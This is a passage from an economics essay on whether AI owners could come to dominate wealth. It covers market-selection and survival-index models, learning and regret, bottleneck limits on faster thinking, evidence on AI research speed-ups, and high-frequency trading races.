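Here ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which the investor discounts the future, and g is the growth rate of the economy. The belief error, b, is the investor's mistake about average growth divided by the volatility of growth. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, derives a more general index that allows for learning and for people who compare themselves with their neighbours. Without those additions, it reduces to the formula above, where g is the growth rate on the logarithmic scale, equal to mean growth minus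 half its variance.

The formula is based on how much an investor would pay today for one more unit of consumption in a future year, if the investor always consumed a fixed share of the economy's output. Impatience lowers this value by ρ for each year of delay. Growth lowers it by a further γg a year, because an extra unit is worth less to someone who is already richer. Here γ is the percentage by which the value of an extra unit falls when consumption rises by 1 percent. Mistaken beliefs lower it by another b²/2 a year on average, because the investor underestimates the probability of the events that actually happen and pays too little for claims on them.

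The index is the sum of these yearly declines. The investor with the lowest index values consumption in the distant future most and outbids everyone else for it. In the long run, any other investor's share of total consumption shrinks each year by the difference between their index and the lowest one, divided by their own γ. These models describe shares of consumption, but an investor whose share of consumption vanishes also loses their share of wealth.

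Faster growth puts cautious investors at a much greater disadvantage. Raising γ from 1 to 3 adds 2g to the index. When the economy grows by 2 percent a year, this is equivalent to 4 points of impatience, so a cautious investor who discounts the future at 1 percent can match bolder rivals who discount it at 5 percent. When the economy grows by 20 percent a year, it is equivalent to 40 points, which no ordinary degree of patience can offset. If the economy does not grow, γ has no effect, as in the earlier theorems, and if it shrinks, the cautious investor has the advantage.

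Suppose that bold investors, with a γ of 1, start with 1 percent of all consumption, and cautious investors, with a γ of 3, have the rest. Both groups are equally patient and accurate. Trade keeps the ratio between the two groups' valuations of an extra unit of consumption fixed, so the bold group's consumption is proportional to the cube of the cautious group's. Each group's share of consumption then depends only on how much the economy has grown.

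| Bold investors' share of consumption | Size of the economy | Cautious investors' consumption | Years at 2% growth | Years at 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 times | 3.3 times | 65 | 6 |
| 50% | 20 times | 10 times | 149 | 15 |
| 90% | 296 times | 30 times | 284 | 28 |

The cautious investors lose most of their share of total wealth but become steadily richer in absolute terms. However, the model has only one kind of good, so it leaves out the possibility that others outbid them for scarce goods such as land.

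### How slow selection is

If investors differ only in their beliefs, those with mistaken beliefs eventually disappear. But in Yan's calibrated model, this process is "excessively slow". As a rough calculation, suppose that growth has a volatility of 3 percent, everyone has a γ of 3, and one group overestimates growth by half a percentage point. Its index is then 1.4 points too high, and its consumption falls behind the other group's by less than half a point a year. Its share of total consumption would take about 1,000 years to fall from half to 1 percent. If the group were wrong by a full point, this would take about 250 years, because the penalty grows with the square of the error.

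Small differences in preferences can outweigh such errors. At 2 percent growth, the group that is wrong by half a point survives if its γ is below about 2.3 instead of 3. At 20 percent growth, a γ of 2.9 is enough. Yan also finds that an investor who makes large, lasting mistakes can come to dominate the market when preferences vary even slightly. If AI owners take over most of the wealth in a fast-growing economy, their success will be weak evidence of how well they forecast.

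How many years selection takes, though, depends on how often people bet. Ann needed about 200 rounds to go from 1 percent to half. That would take 200 years if the coin were flipped once a year, but less than a year if it were flipped every trading day. The results showing slow selection concern beliefs about the growth of a whole economy, which can be observed only gradually, so they are less informative about short-term trading.

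### Why the boldest investor wins in this model

The survival index seems to contradict the Kelly result, in which an investor with a γ of 0.5 took so much risk that their wealth grew only at the safe rate. But the index keeps falling as γ falls, so in a growing economy an investor with a γ of 0.5 should outlast a Kelly investor, who has a γ of 1.

This is because γ also governs saving in this model. It measures how much people dislike consumption that varies with luck or from year to year. Someone who expects to be richer later wants to spend some of that money now if their γ is high, but is content to wait if it is low.

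The effect appears even in an economy without risk. Suppose output grows by 2 percent a year, everyone discounts the future at 3 percent, and investors with a γ of 1 own almost everything. Everyone then earns an interest rate of 5 percent.

| γ | Spending each year, as a share of wealth | Growth of wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% |
| 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 0.7% |

Nobody in this economy takes any risk, but the index still predicts the ranking correctly. Blume and Easley conclude that reading γ as risk aversion is misleading here.

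When the economy is risky, the investor with a γ of 0.5 takes too much risk and loses growth as a result. *Survival in Speculative Markets* (Dindo, 2017) shows that in the standard model, extra saving makes up for this loss. The Kelly result and the survival index are both correct, but the Kelly result compares investors who save equally, while the survival index compares investors whose saving depends on the same γ as their gambles.

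We have no reason to expect the two traits to go together in an AI owner. A system could accept large gambles because its training rewarded high average returns, and also spend heavily on chips and electricity. The survival index would rank such a system far too highly.

### When risk-taking and saving are separate

Recursive preferences let economists separate an investor's risk aversion from the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures how readily the investor postpones consumption when returns are high. In the standard model, this elasticity always equals 1/γ, where γ is the investor's risk aversion. *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences* (Borovička, 2013) lets the two vary independently and finds that the market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets eventually drive out investors with mistaken beliefs, often fails.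 These investors can survive alongside accurate ones, or even drive them out.

Survival depends on what happens once an investor has lost almost everything. Prices then reflect the other side's beliefs, so some assets look badly mispriced to the losing investor and their possible returns look excellent. If the elasticity is above 1, the prospect of high returns makes the investor save more. This extra saving can let the investor "outsave" extinction, in Borovička's word, even if the investor is wrong about the returns.

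The formulas in QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a worked lecture on this model, show how large the effect can be. If γ is 5, the elasticity is 1.5 and volatility is 3 percent, an investor who overestimates growth by one percentage point can survive alongside an accurate one. When the optimist is close to extinction, their wealth grows 1.6 points a year faster than the accurate investor's. About 0.6 points come from holding more of the risky asset and earning its higher average return, and about 1.1 from saving more. When the accurate investor is close to extinction, their wealth grows 1.3 points a year faster than the optimist's, so neither ever disappears. With standard preferences and the same γ, the optimist would save less than the accurate investor and fall behind by 1.1 points a year.

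Two investors with different beliefs can coexist like this only if γ is greater than 1 divided by the elasticity. When γ is low enough, one of them ends up with everything, and which one depends on luck, because an investor who suffers early losses takes positions so volatile that further large losses become likely. When γ is high enough, the more optimistic investor ends up with everything, even with less accurate beliefs, because risky assets then pay a large premium and the optimist holds more of them.

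Optimism can also offset excessive caution. An investor with a γ of 3 puts a third as much money into risky assets as a Kelly investor would. If the same investor believes that the extra return on those assets is three times its true value, they will hold the Kelly portfolio. Dindo finds that such an investor can drive out a cautious one with accurate beliefs, if both save at the same rate. A risky portfolio grows just as fast whether the investor chose it out of risk tolerance or optimism. An overconfident AI system could therefore grow rich in the same way as a risk-tolerant one, at least until its optimism led it to take more risk than a Kelly investor would.

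The standard model's prediction can also fail when γ changes with wealth. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) proves that, with identical, time-separable preferences and complete markets, selection favors accurate beliefs if either total output or γ stays bounded. If γ rises without limit as people get richer, inaccurate investors may keep a lasting share. Constant absolute risk aversion makes γ rise in this way. Two investors who disagree but never raise the sum they bet can transfer only a limited amount to each other each year. As the economy grows, those transfers become a negligible share of total consumption, and the loser keeps almost half of the total.

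### Learning at different speeds

So far the investors have held fixed beliefs, but real investors learn, and an AI system might learn faster. Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) ask how fast an investor has to learn to survive in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. In their model, one of several outcomes occurs in each round, with fixed but unknown probabilities. Investors bet on the outcomes, reinvest everything and revise their bets as they learn.

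An investor's regret is the gap between the logarithm of their wealth and what it would have been under the best fixed division of bets, chosen with hindsight. Even someone who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because luck makes a slightly different division look better afterwards. For two investors A and B who start equally rich,

ln(wealth of A ÷ wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A.

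Because this holds after every round, an investor survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. If A's regret exceeds B's by 2 and the gap stops growing, A's wealth stays at about 14 percent of B's. If the gap grows without limit, however slowly, A's share goes to zero.

Investors can eventually learn the truth and still fail to survive. Suppose an investor bets repeatedly on a coin and starts out treating every probability of heads as possible. Their regret grows roughly as half the logarithm of the number of rounds. After a million rounds it is about 7, or seven millionths per round, and their beliefs are almost perfect. But they have only about a thousandth of the wealth of a rival who knew the odds from the start. Blume and Easley describe the same effect among investors who all eventually learn the truth. Those who have to estimate more unknown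 quantities learn more slowly, and the market eliminates them.

The fastest learners in the model are Bayesians with a short list of candidate theories. A Bayesian gives each theory a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each outcome. If the true theory is on the list, regret stays bounded. For example, a Bayesian who starts with four equally likely theories always has at least a quarter of the wealth of a rival who started equally rich and knew the true theory from the start.

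If the Bayesian's list of theories doesn't include the true one, the Bayesian settles on the nearest theory and keeps losing at a steady rate. Easley and colleagues prove that any "no-regret" learner then drives the Bayesian out of the market, even if the nearest theory is only slightly wrong. A no-regret learner starts without a list of theories and adjusts its bets based on its results. It learns more slowly than the Bayesian, but its average regret per round falls to zero whatever the true probabilities are.

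The Bayesian may be ahead for a long time before that happens. If the best theory on its list is wrong by a small amount ε, the limit on how long it can expect to hold more than half the wealth is proportional to 1/ε² against a rival with the correct theory, and to 1/ε³ against a fast no-regret learner. Halving the error raises the first limit fourfold and the second eightfold. In one simulation, the true probability was 70 percent and the nearest theory on the Bayesian's list was 80 percent. The Bayesian held half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but the rival held nearly all of it in the second half of a million-round run. The rival's options included the correct probability, so the evidence that a learner can win without that help comes from the theorem.

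Small faults in updating are as damaging as a faulty list of theories. A Bayesian who randomly gives each new outcome slightly too much or too little weight never settles on the truth, even if the weights are correct on average. One who has become nearly certain of a theory also reacts too slowly when the world changes. Easley and colleagues propose two simple repairs. The investor can add a little probability back to every theory after each round, so that none falls to zero. Or they can run a no-regret method alongside their own and switch to it permanently if they fall too far behind.

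These results make AI investors' advantage less certain than the phrase "faster learning" suggests. Speed in this model means how much an investor learns from each outcome, and everyone sees the same outcomes at the same time. Thinking faster helps only if it leads to better conclusions from the same data. A quick, confident system with a slightly wrong picture of the economy would eventually lose to a slower, more flexible investor, whether human or machine.

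### Borrowing limits, wages, taxes and market power

In these models, an investor can bet any amount against any mistake. Real lenders require collateral, which limits how much an accurate investor can stake and how much an inaccurate one can lose. *Wealth Dynamics and Asset Prices with Recursive Preferences and Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Rieger, 2018) adds such a limit to a model of this kind, and investors with mistaken beliefs survive in its numerical results. AI might weaken this protection by making it cheaper to create and trade new kinds of claims, which would give people with poor judgement more ways to lose money.

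Wages protect people more directly. Blume and Easley's model gives every investor some income in every period, but lets them sell claims on all of it in advance. An investor who vanishes has in effect signed away all their future earnings. Real workers cannot do that, because bankruptcy cancels debts and courts do not enforce the sale of a lifetime's labour, so someone who loses every bet still gets next month's pay. If wages make up 60 percent of all income, market selection can redistribute only the other 40 percent. This protection weakens as wages fall, and it would disappear if AI drove them towards zero.

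Taxes can stop a group whose wealth grows faster than everyone else's from eventually owning almost everything. Suppose that a small group's wealth grows 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, and that the government taxes all wealth at 2 percent a year and gives the money to everyone outside the group. If the recipients invest the money and nobody changes their behaviour, the group's share of total wealth settles at 1 − 2/5, or 60 percent, instead of approaching 100 percent. With a gap of 20 points, it settles at 90 percent. If the gap is 2 points or less, the group's share falls toward zero.

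The models also assume that no investor is large enough to influence prices. *Monopolistic Trades, Accuracy of Beliefs and the Persistence of Long-Run Profit* (Leoni, 2008) studies a monopolist that hedges against changes in its input prices and has mistaken beliefs about them. Larger mistakes reduce its long-run profits but, within wide limits, never eliminate them, because it has no competitor to take its customers. Market power could therefore protect a badly run human company from AI rivals with better forecasts. It could equally protect the fortune of an AI owner that grew large early and then stopped making good decisions.

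## How much economic growth faster thinking can buy

Besides improving forecasts, faster thinking can let a company reinvest its profits more often and an investor place more bets in a year. How much either gains depends mostly on what happens between decisions.

### Speed, copies, quality and latency

Thinking speed is the number of reasoning steps a mind completes one after another in a given time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers an extreme case, the speed superintelligence. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* defines this as a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book. At a thousand times human speed, a two-week sea crossing would feel like 38 years.

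Running more copies of a mind adds to the total amount of thinking but doesn't speed up any single line of thought. A thousand copies can solve a thousand one-hour maths problems in an hour, but they are little help with a proof in which every step depends on the one before. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, counts those thousand problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

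*Infrathon* (2026) compared how much AI agents could speed up AI software in one long attempt and in several short ones. Two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each worked on six tasks. They spent a fixed amount of chip time either on one long run or on two or four separate short runs, of which only the best counted. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all four on complete systems. On operators, the basic computations that make up a model, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. The short runs could not share their findings, and letting them do so might have closed some of the gap.

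Better thinking is different again. A chess grandmaster with one minute to choose a move will usually beat a beginner who has ten.

Latency, the delay between an event and a party's response to it, depends on distance and equipment as well as on time spent thinking. A simple program next to a stock exchange can respond sooner than a more intelligent one on another continent, which is decisive when only the first to respond gains anything.

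### What a fast mind costs

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by "ems", software copies of particular human brains. He estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further gain costs more than the last. Ems have a lot of room to speed up because brains use many slow cells working in parallel, and electronic circuits change state far faster than those cells do. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson puts the limit on an em's speed at perhaps a billion times human speed.

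If the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a thought costs the same however fast the em thinks. An em running at ten times human speed needs ten times as much hardware, but only for a tenth of the time. The same hardware could run ten ems at human speed and produce the same amount of thinking, but the fast em finishes each thought sooner.

This stops being true for very slow ems. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out that an em running at half speed needs about half the computing power but just as much memory. Once memory makes up most of the cost, slowing the em down further saves almost no money.

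Faster text from today's language models usually costs more per word to produce. A chip produces the most text in total when it works on many requests at once, but each request then takes longer. A customer who wants one answer quickly uses capacity that could have served several others.

Hanson expects ems to run at many different speeds, typically about a thousand times human speed. An em that controls a machine needs to think only about as fast as the machine can move. A robot arm that takes half a second to swing gains little from a controller that could revise its plan a thousand times during the swing. Ems that often talk to each other need similar speeds, so speeds would cluster at standard levels, each about eight times the one below. Ems that deal with people would run at close to human speed.

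Distance also limits useful speed. A signal takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel 15 kilometres and back, which a mind at a thousand times human speed would experience as a tenth of a second. Ems running at that speed would have to stay within about 15 kilometres of each other to talk comfortably.

Whether to use one fast mind or several slower ones depends on how closely the parts of a job must be coordinated. Hanson thinks it would be tempting to have one very fast em write an entire complex program, or fill a thousand management posts in the same organisation, because this would make coordination easy. Several ems would do better where the tasks need different skills. Hanson also expects the fastest minds to lead companies, conduct important negotiations and be richer than slower minds.

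### When thinking is only part of the job

Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop, make and sell a batch of goods, and 60 of those days go on thinking. A mind 100 times as fast does the thinking in 0.6 days. The other 40 days remain, so the cycle takes 40.6 days and the company works about 2.5 times as fast as before. If thinking takes a fraction p of the cycle and becomes s times as fast, then

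overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. However fast the thinking becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 2.5 in this example.

| Share of the cycle spent thinking | Thinking 2 times as fast | 10 times | 100 times | No limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
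| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, the company's cycle takes 46 days. Another tenfold increase in thinking speed would save 5.4 days, while halving the time spent on everything else would save 20.

Shorter cycles can still make wealth grow much faster. If the company earns a 5 percent profit on each batch and reinvests it all, its wealth grows at about 18 percent a year with a 100-day cycle and 44 percent with a 40.6-day cycle. If everyone else's wealth grew at the slower rate, the company would go from 1 percent of all wealth to half in less than 18 years. Infinitely fast thinking would shorten that time by only about five months. Both estimates assume that the company can sell ever larger batches at the same margin and that its rivals never get AI as fast.

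The formula also assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends and that the amount of work other than thinking stays the same. Faster thinking saves less time if people already think while they wait, like an architect who designs the next building while the concrete sets. It saves more if extra thought can replace some of the waiting, as it may for a chemist who needs fewer experiments after planning more carefully.

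### What fills the rest of the cycle

Even an AI system working alone can spend most of its time waiting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), one AI agent designed an image-recognition network, running about a hundred experiments over ten weeks. About 90 percent of that time was spent waiting for chips or training networks. The agent's own activity took up the rest, so an infinitely fast agent would have saved about a week. Safdar and Saadeldin chose to allow only one experiment at a time to make each result easier to interpret. Running several at once would have shortened the project without faster thinking.

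Choosing better experiments can also reduce the waiting. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems and up to 40 hours of computing on one chip. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code, so the test measured only how well each participant planned experiments and interpreted the results. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (margin of error 1.15 to 4.4). If all 40 non-thinking days in the company example were spent on experiments, a reduction of that size and 100-fold faster thinking would together cut the cycle to 18 days.

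Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking between experiments would help. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or its current experiment had finished. It then used computing 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53 percent more. The margin of error includes no improvement, so this is only weak evidence that faster thinking can make up for slow experiments.

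These problems are also unusually favourable to AI, because each has a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. On four of the problems, hiding the scoring method roughly halved Opus 5.0's efficiency, although that drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions from the models and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

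In other industries, delays often have physical or legal causes. A drug trial has to last long enough for patients to recover or relapse, and Delaware's proposed trial of AI-run companies would take 30 months however fast the AIs were. AI could remove some delays that people cause. An AI customer could compare offers in seconds, and robots could work through the night on a building site. But a society that wants people to approve new medicines or power stations will have to accept some delay.

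People who expect explosive growth focus on how long an industry takes to build a copy of itself. If robots could run every mine, factory and power station, and the whole system could copy itself in a year, output could grow at a logarithmic rate of 69 percent a year. If copying took three months, the rate would be 277 percent. Hanson expects an em economy to double every few weeks, based on how long today's factories take to duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates.

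Estimating growth from how quickly industry produces its own mass is probably too optimistic. A cement works produces its own weight in cement long before anyone could build a second works, with its kilns, motors and power lines. The slowest essential part limits the whole system, and that part might be a mine or a chip factory that takes years to build.

Thinking speed has little direct effect on this kind of growth. Hanson considers it a myth that an em economy would grow much faster just because ems think faster, and attributes most of the growth to factories that can make workers as quickly as they make machines. This fits the fact that a given stock of hardware does the same amount of thinking whether its ems run fast or slowly. Fast minds could still increase growth by redesigning factories to copy themselves sooner, but anyone who owned shares in the factories would benefit from that,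 including people who think at ordinary speed.

AI research is the most likely exception, because developers can copy better software immediately. Jaffe and Sherburn cite 2025 work by Davidson and Eth on a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Whether this could happen depends on the extent to which better ideas can make up for limited computing power for experiments.

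### More bets in a year

Faster thinking can also let an investor research more opportunities. Suppose each bet has the same average profit and the same risk, and that the results are independent. Four times as many bets bring four times the average profit but only twice the volatility, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. The reward per unit of risk, S, therefore doubles. Richard Grinold published this relationship in 1989 as the fundamental law of active management:

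S = skill × √(number of independent bets a year),

where skill is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and what actually happens. The growth formula for portfolios contains S², so four times as many bets add four times as much growth at any given level of risk aversion. The table assumes a skill of 0.02, only slightly better than guessing.

| Independent bets a year | S | Growth above the safe rate, γ = 1 | Growth above the safe rate, γ = 3 |
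|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 2 points | 1.1 points |
| 400 | 0.4 | 8 points | 4.4 points |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 32 points | 17.8 points |

A cautious investor with a γ of 3 can match a Kelly investor's growth by making 1.8 times as many bets. A fast AI owner would also gain more from risk tolerance than a slow one. The Kelly investor's lead over an equally fast but cautious rival rises from 0.9 points with 100 bets a year to 14.2 points with 1,600.

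These gains shrink quickly if the bets tend to win and lose together. If every pair of bets has a correlation of c, then N bets are worth only

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, ten bets are worth about 5.3 independent ones and 40 are worth 8.2, so making four times as many raises S² by only about half. No number of bets can be worth more than ten. A fast mind may find it hard to avoid this problem, because the world produces new information at its own pace. If a company publishes its sales once a quarter, an investor who analyses the same figures four times has not found four independent bets.

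The gain is also limited because large investments move prices. Suppose a bet earns 1 percent on a very small stake, but each million dollars invested reduces that return by 0.1 percentage points. The investor makes the most money by staking $5 million, which earns 0.5 percent, or $25,000. That is a useful profit for someone with $5 million but almost nothing for someone with $5 billion. Finding four such bets raises the maximum profit to $100,000, but this also becomes negligible as the fortune grows. A very fast investor could therefore get rich quickly from small opportunities, but then grow their wealth little faster than everyone else.

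More frequent bets also make an investor with poor forecasts lose money faster.

### How fast AI systems work now

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, measures the length of the tasks AI can do, not how fast it does them. An agent's horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks at which the agent is likely to succeed half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes or in five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI works 27 times as fast as people, or that it can work alone for 27 hours.

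METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They write code quickly, often get it right without repeated revisions, and look up less. METR gives no exact figure because the time they take depends on which company runs the model and how testers set up the agent.

Failures cancel much of this advantage. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Across all the work its researchers gave to agents, the success rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. Suppose an agent spends half an hour on a three-hour task, and a person then takes 15 minutes to check the result and does the task from scratch if it is wrong. At a success rate of 46 percent, the work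 takes about 2.4 hours on average, so it gets done only 1.3 times as fast, even though the agent works six times as fast as the person. At 79 percent, it gets done 2.2 times as fast.

AI may also succeed reliably only on much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam raised the OpenAI figure to account for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

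Better AI saves people time on longer projects. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make an AI training program run faster. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This pilot compared two generations of AI, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. At OpenAI, agents have cut the time researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one day, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026).

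Much of the extra output comes from running more agents at once. A Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), counts eight hours of continuous AI work as one agent workday. The daily amount per researcher has risen from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays, which is more than the three that one agent provides by running around the clock. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16.

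AI's clearest advantage over skilled people is cost. An average TasteVal run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, including chip time and the expert's pay. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models cost roughly 3 percent as much as people for tasks at the models' 50 percent time horizon.

People can still be cheaper than AI agents on problems that others have already worked on for a long time. In July, METR (2026) tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The best agents gave better value than people on budgets up to about $3,000, but people gave better value above that. The weakest agents made no real progress. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, so those runs would have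 been at most 30 percent cheaper even if the agents' thinking had been free. METR admits that its set-up used experiments wastefully. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that the test left out newer models, including Fable 5 and Opus 5.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether faster individual work speeds up a whole company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated it made them about 12 times as productive. But since October 2025 the company's models have improved only about 1.9 times as fast as before. If both figures were accurate, the bottleneck formula would imply that AI speeds up only about half of the work that progress depends on.

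The figure of 12 is probably too high, however. METR considers it very weak evidence because it comes from quick answers employees gave in informal polls, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure of 1.9 is also uncertain, and it compares two periods rather than work with and without AI. METR attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI and found no sign of major obstacles in the next 12 months, although it has little confidence in that forecast. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

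## Markets in which the fastest takes the gain

In most businesses, a small gain in speed brings at most a small gain in output, as the bottleneck formula shows. But some markets pay only the first to respond.

Suppose two traders compete for a $100 prize that goes to the first to respond to a piece of news. One responds in 10 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) and the other in 11. The first trader gets the whole $100, although nobody could notice a lead that short. Responding in 1 millisecond would earn it nothing more in this race. But if the slower trader got down to 9 milliseconds while the first stayed at 10, it would win the $100 instead.

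### Why competitors spend the prize on speed

Suppose such prizes add up to $10 million a year, and each of two traders can buy a faster connection for $4 million. If neither buys one, each wins half the races and earns $5 million. If only one buys, it wins every race and keeps $6 million after paying for the connection, while the other earns nothing. If both buy, each again wins half the races but keeps only $1 million.

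Buying is better whatever the other trader does, so both buy and together spend $8 million competing for $10 million. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of how financial markets work, describes the speed race in finance as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, where each firm's best choice leaves them all worse off.

If a third trader bought the connection too, each would win only $3.3 million, which is less than the connection costs. The expense of staying fast keeps the number of serious competitors small. Because of this expense, faster AI might not make its owners rich in such a market. If several of them have it, much of the gain goes to the companies that sell chips and network links.

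### Races on stock exchanges

High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second, is the best-measured example. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share at £10.00, and then public news makes it worth £10.02. Other firms try to buy at £10.00 before the seller can cancel the offer. Economists call this latency arbitrage. It takes no special knowledge, because everyone can see the news.

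The races exist because exchanges process messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Even if six equally fast firms saw the news at the same instant, one message would still come first. The firm that posted the offer would cancel it in time in only one race in six. To cover its losses in the other five, it has to sell at slightly higher prices and buy at slightly lower ones, which costs other investors money.

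*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange. The study used every message between traders and the exchange, including the failed attempts to trade or cancel that ordinary market data leave out. There were about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, covering 350 of the largest UK companies. The study counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

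Shares of companies in the FTSE 100, an index of the 100 largest companies listed in London, each had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner's most common lead was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). Races accounted for about 22 percent of trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 percent of them. In about 4 percent of races, the winner was lucky, because the exchange's systems processed its message first although a rival's had arrived slightly earlier.

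The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth showed a loss when the researchers checked the price one second later. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading, or 42 pence for every £10,000 of shares traded. Investors normally lose about 3 basis points to the gap between buying and selling prices, and Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would reduce this cost by 17 percent.

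"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" estimates that races between high-speed traders are worth about £60 million a year in the UK. Its estimate for stock markets worldwide in 2018 is $4.8 billion, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide estimate is rough because it assumes that races take the same share of trading everywhere as in London. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures (contracts to trade at a set price on a later date).

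More recent evidence suggests that the races continue but doesn't give a better estimate of their value. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, finds trades only microseconds apart. Races are the leading explanation, but CME's public data omit the failed orders that could confirm it.

Competition has also become faster in cryptocurrency trading. *A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026) tracks a form of arbitrage that requires two trades in quick succession. At first, the largest share of this trading on the exchange Binance came from traders who left 70 to 80 milliseconds between the two trades. By the last months of the data, almost all of it came from traders who left less than 10 milliseconds. Profit per pair of trades also fell, as one would expect if more competitors had become fast.

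### Changing the rules of the race

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes that exchanges collect orders and match them together at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Everyone who trades in a batch gets the same price. A 10-microsecond lead then matters only if the deadline falls between the two firms' messages, and the chance of that is about one in 10,000. A firm with an outdated offer usually has time to withdraw it. If it doesn't withdraw the offer in time, the firms that want to buy have to outbid each other, which pushes the price up towards the share's new value.

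An exchange can also end the race by deliberately delaying messages, but only if it delays some more than others, because an equal delay doesn't change which message arrives first. If it delays attempts to trade on posted offers but lets cancellations through at once, the firm that posted an offer can withdraw it before anyone exploits it.

Arbitrum, a blockchain network, runs an auction called Timeboost in which the highest bidder gets a 200-millisecond head start over other traders for one minute. Traders on networks of this kind often send many copies of the same transaction, hoping one will arrive first, and pay fees on the copies that fail. Capponi and Zhu (2025), in *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races*, compared Arbitrum with similar networks and found that the auctions reduced this duplication and increased the platform's revenue. Traders without the head start failed more often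 when several traders competed for the same opportunity.

Exchanges have a financial reason to resist batch auctions, because they sell traders fast connections and space for computers next to the exchange's own. Capponi and Zhu suggest that exchanges could find selling head starts more acceptable, since they would keep the proceeds.

### Sellers that change prices faster

A speed advantage in retail can raise the profits of both the slower seller and the faster one. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more.

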